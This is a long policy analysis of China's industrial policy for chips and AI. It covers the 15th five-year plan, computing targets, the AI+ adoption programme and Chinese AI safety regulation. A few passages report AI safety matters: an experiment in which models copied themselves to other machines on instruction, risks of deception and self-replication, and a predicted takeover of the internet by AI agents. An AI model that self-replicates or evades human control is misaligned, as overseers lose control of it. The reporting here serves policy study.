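The average private fund manager preferred investors without government ties. This preference was strongest among the best-performing managers, but managers of government-owned firms did not share it. Political interference in investment decisions appeared to be the main reason. Guidance funds may therefore find it hardest to recruit the managers they most need, which would also help explain why so much of their "social capital" comes from other parts of the state.

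The experiment measured managers' preferences, but a manager who prefers private money may still accept government money if no one else is offering any. Chipmakers were often in that position in 2014. The experiment also did not measure whether government-backed funds earn lower returns.

### Why provinces copy one another

In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to classify about three million central, provincial and city documents from 2000 to 2022, recording which industries each government supported and with which tools. Earlier research had lacked detailed data on this scale, according to VoxChina's shorter account of the work, also titled *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*.

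According to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, cities tend to support industries in which they already have some strength, especially in richer regions. As an industry matures, their policy tools shift from cheap land and subsidies for new firms to research, training and help with suppliers. But many cities copy the policies of others. Firms in these "follower" cities have lower revenue, profits and productivity, and the city governments make less use of the more advanced tools. Copying may not cause all of this, because cities with weak firms and few skilled officials are probably more likely to copy.

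Officials have good reasons to follow Beijing's list of priorities, besides easier access to land and loans. If a favoured industry fails, an official who backed it can say he was following national policy, an excuse he would not have for an idea of his own. Local governments also share in the taxes that local factories pay, so they gain little revenue from a better factory in the next province. And officials often move on after a few years, when a new factory already counts in the output figures but it may still be unclear whether it can make a profit.

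Provinces can each make a sensible decision to build factories and together build far too many. Suppose a solar panel costs 100 yuan to make, 70 for materials and wages and 30 to pay for the factory. A company that has already built its factory is better off selling at 75 yuan than closing, because it earns 5 yuan toward a cost it can no longer avoid. If ten provinces have built twice as much capacity as buyers need, competition can push the price down toward 70 yuan, and every company loses money. If a city pays its factory 10 yuan a panel to protect jobs, that factory can stay open at a price of 60 yuan and may outlast a more efficient one elsewhere. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) lists such destructive competition between local governments among the problems of China's approach.

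Buyers, including those abroad, benefit from the low prices. But companies without profits have less money for research, and their banks and local governments may have to absorb the losses.

Duplication can also be useful, because nobody knows at the start which design or company will turn out best, and several provinces backing different firms will try more possibilities than one ministry would. Aghion, Cai and colleagues studied medium and large Chinese firms from 1998 to 2007 and found in *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015) that government support increased productivity growth when it went to competitive industries or when officials spread it in ways that kept competition alive. Competition works best when firms try different things, can sell across provincial borders and go out of business if they fail. Local governments weaken it when they buy only from local firms or keep failing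 ones open.

### Is productivity the wrong test?

Defenders of Chinese policy can reply that it was meant to secure supplies, not to raise productivity. A domestic chip may be worth having even if it costs more than an imported one, if a foreign government might cut off the imports. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes how self-reliance became a larger aim of Made in China 2025 after the plan was launched.

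This reply has merit, but it does not excuse the early results. In 2015 the State Council itself listed higher labour productivity among the programme's goals for 2025. Security also does not require subsidies that reward firms for hiring a few people for a year.

The security argument for domestic chips is like the argument for buying insurance. Suppose using domestic chips costs an industry an extra 10 billion yuan a year, and an embargo would cost it 150 billion. If the chance of an embargo is 10 percent a year, the expected annual loss is 15 billion, and the domestic chips are worth the price. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is 7.5 billion, and the chips are not worth the price unless the government is willing to pay extra to avoid a disaster. The calculation assumes that the domestic chips would prevent the loss.

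Industrial policy may also change the chance of an embargo. Branstetter and Li argue that Made in China 2025 contributed to the trade conflict that brought tariffs and export controls. If so, a policy meant to protect China against an embargo made one more likely. A Chinese planner could answer that the United States would have restricted a strong rival anyway, and that a country with its own suppliers is harder to threaten.

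Falling imports are poor evidence that China could withstand an embargo. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* attributes much of China's lower dependence on imports to pressure on foreign companies to make their products in China, and foreign-owned factories do little to protect against an embargo. A better test would be to estimate how much a factory could produce, and for how long, if all foreign supplies and services stopped. Investigators would have to trace each important input back through several suppliers, measure stockpiles, and try the domestic substitutes in normal production. They would also need to know the substitutes' cost and how quickly firms could increase output. Much of this information is secret, so outsiders learn mostly from actual embargoes, such as the one that cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

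Rhodium Group found that Chinese firms had become largely self-sufficient in car antennas and in-car communication systems without becoming competitive abroad. That may be enough for planners worried about embargoes, but it would disappoint those who wanted world-leading companies.

### How far the findings apply to chips and AI

The studies of listed firms leave out most of the companies that matter for advanced chips and AI. From 2007 to 2018, SMIC was listed in Hong Kong and New York rather than Shanghai or Shenzhen, Huawei and YMTC were unlisted, and DeepSeek did not exist. The samples do include ZTE, which spent the most on research of any firm in the subsidies study. Direct subsidies were also only part of the support for chipmakers, which got much of their money as equity from the Big Fund and local funds. The productivity estimates are therefore a weaker guide to chip companies than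 the finding that officials favour large firms and jobs, which probably applies to them too because the same local governments hand out the money.

Two lessons from shipbuilding seem to apply to chips. Rewarding companies just for entering the industry attracts weak ones, as Wuhan Hongxin showed, and memory chips go through booms and busts as shipping does. But the finding that costs exceeded benefits may not apply to chips. Shipbuilding was an old technology, and few other industries depended on Chinese yards. Chipmakers learn a lot by producing in volume, and a country that cannot buy advanced chips may fall behind in many other fields. The possible benefits are therefore larger than for ships, but chips are also harder to make, and no study has yet weighed those benefits against the cost of China's chip programmes.

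Rhodium Group found that Chinese companies advanced most in sectors that needed a lot of capital, had a large and often state-supported market, or were too new to have an established leader. Chipmaking needs a lot of capital and has a large market, but TSMC and ASML already lead it, with decades of experience. AI was closer to having no established leader when language models were new.

For AI, the best evidence on a specific policy is still the facial-recognition study, but we can learn little from it about language models. Competition between AI developers has probably been useful, since they try different methods and publish many of the results. But while advanced chips are scarce, each company that trains a similar model uses chips that another could have used to train a better one. Shipyards did not face this problem, because a province can always order more steel.

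## The 15th plan, 2026 to 2030: what it asks of AI and chips

China's planners knew the country was short of advanced chips when they wrote the 15th plan, and much of its text on AI is about making more of them and wasting fewer. The plan also gives AI far more space than before. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions, up from six, and Hofman found that "artificial intelligence" appears more often than any other main policy term he tracked, while "strategic emerging industries", the slogan of 2010, has become much rarer. Yet the three headline indicators for innovation are the same as in the 14th plan: growth in R&D spending, high-value patents, and the core digital industries' share of GDP. None of them measures chips or AI directly, so officials could in principle miss every aim described below and still meet all 20 headline targets.

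### "Unconventional measures" for chips

The plan's strongest language on chips is in Chapter 8, which promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in six fields (EUCLERA's translation). Integrated circuits are listed first, followed by machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The chapter doesn't define "unconventional", but it names several ways to organise the work.

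In an "open competition", officials publish a technical problem and let any qualified team bid to solve it. In "race-track" selection, they set several teams to work on the same problem and keep the ones that make progress. They may also offer prizes, or pay a subsidy only after a project succeeds. With such a subsidy, the state pays nothing if the project fails, but the team has to fund the work up front. Finding, say, 100 million yuan is much easier for Huawei than for a start-up.

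Chapter 8 also promises a better way to assign specialists to major tasks, and calls the approach the "new whole-of-nation system", after the method China used to build the atomic bomb. To fix that method's main weakness, its lack of ordinary customers, planners want officials to plan research, standards and commercial use together. Chapter 4 promises better support for the first users of new machines, materials or software. A chipmaker that tries the first Chinese machine of its kind could ruin thousands of wafers, so it will usually wait for others to go first unless the state shares the risk.

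A box in Chapter 5 calls for Chinese companies to refine mature process nodes, improve advanced ones, and develop equipment, materials, high-performance processors and high-density memory. It also lists three-dimensional chips, which Huawei already uses in phones, and two newer materials, gallium oxide and diamond, which suit high-voltage chips. A second box, in Chapter 8, adds AI chips and the basic software that runs on them.

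Unlike the programmes of 2006 and 2014, neither box gives a process node or a date, and neither mentions lithography. Planners may have learned from Made in China 2025 that foreign governments quote published targets back at them. They may also not know how far Chinese factories can advance without EUV machines. The government still planned up to 500 billion yuan in additional chip subsidies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, which MERICS analyst Arcesati wrote shortly before the NPC approved the plan. That is well above the 344 billion yuan of the Big Fund's third phase. In the DigiChina forum, Triolo suggests that the plan has no headline target because Beijing no longer aims only to catch up at one process node, and is also trying to strengthen the software, data and computing services around the chip.

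For most other industries, planners promise support that is less selective. Chapter 4 says that industrial policy should become more "universal", which suggests rules open to any firm, and that officials should have ways to end a policy as well as start one. Chapter 10 promises a larger tax deduction for research. If the extra deduction rose from 100 to 120 percent of research spending, a profitable company that spent 100 yuan would save 55 yuan in tax instead of 50. This approach is closer to the terms that helped SMIC after 2000 than to Project 908. Chip companies would get both the general rules and the special projects.

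Chapter 10 also gives leading companies more say over the technical route, partners and spending in state research projects. Ben Murphy of CSET explains in the DigiChina forum that state universities and institutes make a much larger share of breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that Chinese companies often fail to turn them into products. The 14th plan called only once for strengthening companies' role in innovation, while the 15th gives the subject a whole chapter. Murphy takes this as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse, though it could also mean that the leadership cares about it more.

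### The national computing network

The planners mainly want to reduce waste at local data centres by connecting them. Officials would monitor how busy each centre is and send work to those with spare chips. Suppose two centres have 1,000 chips each, with one full and the other 20 percent busy. Without a connection, 800 chips sit idle while customers queue for the first centre. The network extends "East Data, West Computing", a programme launched in 2022 to place more data centres in western regions with cheap power. By June 2026 China had more than 70 major links around its computing hubs, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026).

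Distance is a small obstacle for much of this work. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, a delay that hardly matters for training a model, though it might for a self-driving car. Incompatible chips are a bigger problem, since a program written for Nvidia's chips won't run on Huawei's without changes. A network also can't turn fifty small centres into one large one, because the chips in a big training run must exchange data constantly, but it can free the large centres for such runs by moving smaller jobs elsewhere. Planners have not decided how large the largest centres should be, and Chapter 12 calls only for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" clusters.

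Chapter 12 also favours national hubs over local projects. Other regions may expand "moderately" if they have suitable conditions and their users need fast responses. Public bodies can buy or rent computing services, which gives them less reason to build their own centres.

The Outline has no target for computing capacity, but MIIT's plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (September 2026), sets a goal of 9,800 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing", the kind used for AI, by 2030. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. China had 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025, so capacity would have to grow by 44 percent a year.

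That is much slower than the recent pace. Capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, according to *电子信息制造业迎重磅规划，明确四大方向、30万亿营收目标* (Zhu, 2026). If it kept growing at that rate, China would reach the 2030 target around the end of 2027. The ministry may expect chips to become harder to get, or it may have set a target it was sure to beat.

The target also looks modest compared with American supply. If the ministry counts 16-bit calculations, which its plan doesn't specify, one EFLOPS equals roughly a thousand Nvidia H100 chips. China would have had the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100s in June 2026, and meeting the target would give it 9.9 million in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million in 2026 alone. On the same assumption, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has less than 4 percent of the national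 total, which suggests that the country's chips are widely scattered.

MIIT wants "orderly" construction of clusters of 10,000, 100,000 and more chips, and more work to make Chinese AI chips usable in them. New large data centres should use less than 0.2 watts for cooling and other overheads for each watt of computing, down from 0.25 in 2025. The ministry expects telecoms operators and larger internet companies to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure over the five years, hardly more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five. Much of the extra computing would therefore have to come from better or cheaper chips, or from money these companies previously spent on other things, such as mobile networks.

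The target counts installed chips, so a local official can still help to meet it with a data centre that few people use. Schaefer's account of the earlier building race makes this weakness easy to see. MIIT calls for automatic monitoring of how much work the centres do, but none of its 13 indicators measures use.

### Data, models and general AI

Chapter 12 treats computing, algorithms and data as the three inputs an AI industry needs. It promises collections of training text and high-quality datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, healthcare and finance. The state may be more useful in supplying these industry datasets than it was to the developers of language models. Years of readings from power stations or hospital scanners are rarely published, and in China most of the organisations that hold them belong to the state. Officials will have to decide which companies get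 access, so Murphy's question about research data applies here too.

For algorithms, planners want more efficient training and closer cooperation among makers of models, chips, cloud services and applications. They also list the kinds of AI to encourage, including agents, robots and models that handle images and sound as well as text. The list ends with "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", for which they give no date, budget or project.

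Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, interprets this phrase as deliberate restraint. The premier's work report, which covers the tasks for 2026, didn't mention general AI. She infers that officials consider general AI worth researching for the longer term and want companies to focus on making today's AI useful. She contrasts this with the United States, where the leading laboratories' predictions about AGI dominate the discussion. She also argues that the Chinese term means "general-purpose" AI and refers to the range of uses, not to humanlike intelligence, but this argument is weak because the same term is the usual Chinese translation of AGI.

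Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Jamestown Foundation traces the aim of developing AGI through official documents back to 2017, so whether the plan was first depends on which documents and wordings count.

Under brain science, a box in Chapter 8 includes the aim to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This passage also bears on AGI, although Costigan says the phrase in Chapter 12 is as close as the plan gets to it. Researchers in brain-inspired AI try to copy the way the brain works, which is not how companies make today's leading models. According to Xinhua's *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间* (2026), MIIT in August 2026 also named brain-inspired intelligence and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, among the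 frontier technologies it would pursue. The 2017 plan had backed the wrong kind of AI, and planners now seem to be supporting several possible successors to language models.

Other readers of the plan stress its ambition. Triolo thinks AI has gone from one priority among many to the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. Chorzempa sees striking similarities to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both governments describe AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open-source models despite the risks. China's plan uses military language for technical work and refers to winning the initiative in "fierce international competition". Chorzempa thinks the biggest difference is that Washington mainly wants to remove rules, while Beijing wants the state to build up domestic supplies. The German Marshall Fund's *China's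 Next Technology Push* finds that the plan focuses on practical use at home and takes a bolder tone abroad. The new plan calls on China to "lead" global economic governance, whereas the 2016 plan used the words "participate in".

Costigan is persuasive about how urgent officials consider general AI. The missing target proves little, since the Outline has no target for advanced chips either, and few people doubt that the leadership wants those. The wording is better evidence, because planners promised "unconventional measures" for chips and "exploring" for general AI. But this shows only what the state is asking for. Costigan notes that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, and nothing in the plan's chapters on AI discourages him.

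### AI+ and its adoption targets

Planners put much more detail into AI+, the programme to spread AI through the economy. The State Council launched it in August 2025, and Chapter 13 of the Outline divides it into six fields:

| Field | Examples from the plan |
|---|---|
| Science | Models for research; scientific datasets |
| Industry | Product design; forecasting of solar and wind power; crop disease control |
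| Consumption | AI phones, computers and household robots |
| Well-being | AI tutors; help with diagnosis in local clinics |
| Governance | Workplace safety; disaster relief; public security |
| Global cooperation | Shared standards; open-source communities |

The 2025 document set the programme's adoption targets: AI devices, agents and applications should reach 70 percent "penetration" by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and be everywhere by 2035. Arcesati considers these figures signals of where officials and companies should direct their efforts, rather than binding targets. That seems right, because it's unclear what they measure. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, China could reach 90 percent through ordinary phone sales.

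Official figures on current use illustrate the problem. According to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), the NDRC puts the penetration of AI in key industries above 80 percent. Only about 30 percent of larger manufacturers use AI, so the two figures can both be right only if they measure different things. For example, the NDRC's figure could be the share of industries in which at least one company uses AI, even if most companies in every industry don't. Xinhua doesn't explain how the NDRC calculated it.

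#### What the NDRC promised in November

At a press conference on 3 November 2026, the NDRC said that to carry out AI+, it would first organise projects for mining, work at heights and disaster relief. CCTV's *“十五五”时期我国将深化拓展“人工智能+”行动* (2026) reports that such work is officially described as dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult. This is a sensible place to start because a robot that inspects a mine can be worth its price even if it is slower than a person.

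The NDRC will also continue to build national pilot bases, where companies can test AI on real tasks before they pay to install it. China has more than 30 of these bases. At one in Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is working on software for design, production and management, and plans 20 demonstration projects that other factories could copy. Each base is supposed to turn its results into standards that later factories can build on.

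Factories may still be slow to copy the demonstrations. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) quotes Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, as saying that the models are not the main obstacle in manufacturing. Factories have strict requirements for data and reliability, each production line is different, and adapting a model can cost more than it saves. A program that judges 99 percent of parts correctly would still make 100 mistakes a day in a factory that produces 10,000 parts daily.

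#### Arcesati's doubts

Arcesati doubts that spreading AI everywhere will solve as many problems as the Party hopes. Officials have presented AI as an answer to the ageing population, weak consumption, crime and climate change. She points out that fast automation could cost jobs, that data centres need a lot of power and water, and that rigid agencies and state-owned companies may not know how to use the technology. Local governments short of cash are joining AI+ anyway, and many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit.

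She suggests judging the programme by output per worker in each industry instead of by the number of robots. The plan's headline indicators include labour productivity, with a target of growing faster than GDP. But that target is easy to meet when the workforce is shrinking. If the economy grows by 5 percent and the number of workers falls by 1 percent, output per worker rises by about 6.1 percent, even if no company has bought any AI. The figure for 2025 was also 6.1 percent. Her test works only if it is applied industry by industry and compares companies that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't.

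She is not sceptical of the focus on practical use, which she says others often praise as pragmatic. Hofman adds that open models like DeepSeek's could help AI spread faster in China than in countries that rely on closed ones, because a company can adapt an open model without asking its developer.

### The money and the September electronics plan

The R&D indicator is the closest thing in the Outline to a budget for these goals, though it covers all types of research, by both companies and the state. R&D spending was 2.8 percent of GDP in 2025, or about 3.9 trillion yuan. The table compares the plan's minimum growth rate for R&D spending with the 2025 rate. The last column assumes the economy grows 4.5 to 5 percent a year.

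| R&D growth a year | Total growth by 2030 | Spending in 2030, at 2025 prices | Share of GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (the plan's minimum) | 40% | 5.5 trillion yuan | About 3.1% |
| 9.1% (as in 2025) | 55% | 6.1 trillion yuan | 3.4–3.5% |

The difference in 2030 alone would be about 560 billion yuan, more than the Big Fund's entire third phase. Companies and ministries could slow their research considerably and still meet the target. This doesn't show that planners expect a slowdown, since the target is a minimum and the 14th plan had the same one.

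Some of the state's share pays for the national science and technology major projects, the successors to the megaprojects of 2006. Under Chapter 8, officials are to continue these projects and start early on a new set for 2035. The chapter also promises a larger share of research money for original and disruptive projects, and new ways to choose projects on which reviewers disagree. Without these changes, an unusual approach to AI might lose out to safer proposals.

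MIIT and the NDRC set more specific industrial goals in their joint plan for electronics manufacturing in mid-September 2026. Larger companies in the sector are meant to raise their combined revenue from 17.4 trillion yuan in 2025 to more than 30 trillion in 2030, according to China Daily's *Blueprint significant for e-info sector* (2026). They are also meant to spend 3.5 percent of revenue on research, or about 1.05 trillion yuan a year if they just meet the revenue goal. In November the NDRC added a forecast for six "emerging pillar industries", including chips, aerospace and biomedicine.

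| Goal or forecast | 2025 | 2030 | Growth needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics revenue | 17.4 trillion yuan | Over 30 trillion yuan | 11.5% |
| Output of the six pillar industries | Almost 6 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | About 11% |
| Intelligent computing | 1,590 EFLOPS | 9,800 EFLOPS | 44% |

The electronics plan has 17 tasks, and the first is "full-chain breakthroughs" in chips. Global Times says this task covers design, manufacturing, packaging, equipment, materials and design software, because a foreign government that can cut off any one of them can stop the rest. Zhang Xiaorong, the research institute director, told the newspaper that the 30 trillion yuan goal "lacks a foundation" without chips that China controls.

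The sector's recent growth makes that doubtful. Revenue rose by 18.5 percent in the first half of 2026, and profits almost doubled, while China still depended on foreign machines and memory. If revenue grew that fast for the whole year, it would need to grow by only 9.8 percent a year afterwards to reach 30 trillion yuan. The sector also includes phones, computers, batteries and solar panels, so companies could reach that goal without a breakthrough in advanced chips, which makes revenue a poor measure of progress on the plan's first task.

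For AI, the two ministries want support for clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Horinger has about 113,000, so such clusters could be several times as large. Zhu reports that the ministries also want chips, operating systems, programming tools and models to work through common, open interfaces. A developer who has adapted a model to Huawei's chips could then move it to Cambricon's with little extra work. Smaller chipmakers would gain most. Huawei has less reason to help, because developers who have spent months learning its software are likely to stay with it.

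The ministries also promise to curb "cutthroat competition" and to warn companies when an industry is building too much capacity, according to Xinhua. These measures respond to the overbuilding that economists have found in industries where provinces copy one another. But the revenue target encourages more building, because a provincial official who wants to show progress toward 30 trillion yuan will still find it easier to support another factory than to close one.

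Procurement preferences, such as the proposed 20 percent price discount, are meant to help the new products find buyers. The policy can work even if domestic chips don't replace foreign ones everywhere. Arcesati describes a "mix-and-match" approach in which Chinese companies use controlled amounts of foreign chips for the most advanced tasks, while Huawei and others improve and win customers elsewhere.

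### No separate national plan for AI

By early December 2026 the government had published many sector plans, but apparently none for AI alone. Xinhua's *China's sector-specific plans map out path to high-quality development* (2026) surveys the national plans issued by late November, including the first ever for urban renewal, consumption, sports and tourism. AI appears only within other plans, such as the employment plan, which calls for measures to create jobs as AI advances. In October the Party's cyberspace commission also issued a plan on digital technology in general. Xinhua's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026) lists the plan's ten tasks, none specifically about AI.

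One reason may be that the State Council's 2017 AI plan still runs until 2030, and the 2025 AI+ document has its own targets for that year. Another may be that AI now concerns so many ministries that no single ministry can write a plan for it. As a result, MIIT handles chips and computing, the NDRC coordinates AI+, and other ministries deal with AI in their own fields. This division of responsibility suits a programme to spread AI through the economy better than it would suit a national effort to build one very powerful model, which would need someone in charge of the money and the chips.

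Local governments have been less hesitant. Chongqing published its own five-year AI plan in August 2026, with sections on manufacturing, farming and future industries. Kou (2026), in *多地发布“十五五”专项规划 重点发力“人工智能+”行动*, describes several others. In its digital economy plan, Beijing aims to seize the "commanding heights" of next-generation AI by exploring new kinds of model. Hubei wants to combine AI with industry, and Guangxi wants to become a centre for AI in finance.

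Some of these places have good reasons for their choices. Beijing, for example, has Tsinghua University and many of the country's AI researchers. But Chen Xiaohua, an expert interviewed by Kou, has already reminded local governments to specialise in different things. Zhu Keli, the head of a Chinese research institute, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first because the benefits are easy to measure, and warned against rushing to follow the trend in schools, hospitals and government. Officials received similar advice about chip factories in 2020, after the money in Wuhan was gone.

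## Chinese policy on AI risk and answers to calls for a slowdown

The advice to go slowly in schools and hospitals is about where AI is worth using. China also regulates the companies that develop AI. It began issuing these rules at the end of 2021, earlier than most governments, and its main concern was what people would see and read online.

### What developers must do before release

The first rules took effect in March 2022 and cover recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos or news stories a person sees. If an algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The company states the algorithm's type and where it is used, and includes its own security assessment. In January 2023 the CAC extended registration to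 programs that generate or alter voices, faces and other media.

Since August 2023, developers have also needed a security assessment for generative AI services they offer to the public in mainland China. Officials call this "filing", but it works more like a licence. Developers give the provincial cyberspace office their test results, their list of blocked words and access to the model, then wait for approval before a full launch. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the procedure. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, listed five more in Shanghai and two in Beijing between June and September 2026.

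In February 2024 a national standards committee published the tests that developers should run. A national standard with largely the same tests followed in November 2025.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |
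| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. The third test must include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so developers can't pass by making the model refuse anything political. The committee listed 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government or split the country. Others include discrimination, leaks of personal data and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

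### Information control and dangerous capability

These tests mostly check the content of a model's answers. Researchers who worry about advanced AI care more about dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a pathogen, or copying itself to other machines. A model with expert hacking ability could pass all four tests if its answers always followed the official account of Chinese history, while a much weaker model could fail because its answers about the Tiananmen protests of 1989 were too candid.

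The two kinds of control overlap, since a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb satisfies both. The CAC now has staff who test models and the power to delay a release. If the leadership wanted a test for hacking or weapons knowledge, the CAC could add it to a procedure developers already follow.

The same procedure would be harder to use for a pause, which would have to restrict training. The 2023 rules cover services for the public and exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public. A company can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

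Officials have dealt with dangerous capabilities mainly through guidance. The 2024 standard listed long-term risks for developers to watch for, such as deception and self-replication, but included no test for either. The same committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework is voluntary and discusses loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In February 2025 several Chinese institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model.

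Chinese researchers have gone further than the regulators. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai told two AI models to copy themselves and gave them the necessary tools and access to their own weights. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment is evidence of technical skill and not of any tendency to escape. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, proposed "red lines" for capabilities that developers should not allow. The laboratory tested leading models of the time and found that none had crossed a red line, though some were close enough to need stronger safeguards.

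Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments in December 2024 on matters such as testing and security teams. Zhipu had already signed stronger commitments at an international summit in Seoul that May. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below a set threshold. This is a conditional pause, but each company sets its own threshold and nobody can enforce the promise.

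### Chapter 14 of the 15th plan

Chapter 14 of the Outline calls for managing AI risks across a system's whole life. The existing assessment focuses on the point just before release, when officials can most easily block a model. Some risks arise earlier, for example when a developer trains a model on stolen personal data. Others arise after release, since a model that was harmless as a chatbot may become dangerous once a company connects it to a power station's controls or users find a way around its refusals. To manage all these risks, regulators would need reports from developers while a model is in use and a way to make them fix or withdraw it.

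In April 2025, Xi told the Political Bureau that AI brought risks China had never faced before. He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. The planners later made his instruction a task for the next five years.

It is uncertain how much the task will count. No headline indicator measures AI safety, but if officials class AI risk as a security matter, under Chapter 62 they would assign responsibility for it to named bodies, which is firmer treatment than AI+ gets. A limit on capability would be a further step, because a developer can manage each system's risks from design to retirement and still make each new system more powerful than the last.

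### From Bletchley to the World AI Cooperation Organization

In October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which said that AI should always remain under human control. It also opposed technological monopolies and "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI. Chinese diplomats have repeated both positions ever since.

In November 2023 China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at an AI summit in Britain. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to study the risks together, but they did not agree to limit development. China did not join a separate arrangement at the summit under which a smaller group of governments would test new models with the companies that made them. In May 2024 it took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers'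 statement.

China then put more effort into its own proposals. Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Much of the Chinese plan is about sharing infrastructure, data and training with poorer countries. The part on safety proposes sorting AI risks by type and severity, building a testing system, and sharing information about threats.

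On the same day, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that autumn. Chinese officials want the organisation to coordinate rules and standards and to help developing countries catch up. They have not described it as a body that would inspect laboratories or license training runs. The emphasis on spreading AI continued the following year. *Hong Kong can serve as a ‘launch pad’ for AI firms* (Li, 2026) notes that Xi called in July 2026 for AI to become a driving force for shared prosperity in all countries.

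Helping more countries use AI is compatible with pausing the development of frontier models, since most of these countries need today's models, not stronger ones. It is harder to combine with export controls, which Chinese diplomats object to in nearly every document of this kind.

### Chinese scientists who have signed warnings

Some of China's best-known AI researchers have called for more caution about AI than their government has. In March 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, he and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

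In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines for AI. They said no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should substantially help anyone make weapons of mass destruction. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, signed the list. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang supported a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public supported building it.

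These scientists speak only for themselves, but some of them have influence, and signing such warnings does not seem to have hurt their standing. In June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting, Xi wrote to Yao to praise his work at Tsinghua. The signatures are good evidence that a Chinese expert can support a pause in public, but weak evidence that the leadership agrees.

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

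On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous. He urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and the rental of chips abroad.

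The two requests fit together from an American point of view. If American companies are nine months ahead, they can spend three months on safety and still be six months ahead, and the controls protect the lead that lets them wait. For Beijing, the same proposal means both slowing down and accepting second place. In the ABC News report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power.

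The timing was also bad, because a few days earlier three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless.

Chinese officials and commentators replied within days. The table sorts their objections by whether they would still apply to a proposed slowdown without the chip controls. The answers in the last column are inferences, because nobody asked them this directly.

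| Speaker | Role | Objection | Would it apply without the controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun | Foreign ministry spokesperson | Fear-mongering and confrontation disrupt global governance | Unclear |
| Commerce ministry | Government | The United States is pursuing "technological hegemony" | Mostly not |
| Global Times editorial | State newspaper | The essay is a plan to contain China | Mostly not |
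| Xiang Ligang | Telecoms commentator | Amodei wants cooperation while widening the American lead | Mostly not |
| Ma Jihua | Telecoms expert | No company will really slow down | Yes |
| Li Yong | Researcher at a trade association | Companies use talk of runaway AI to protect their investments | Yes |

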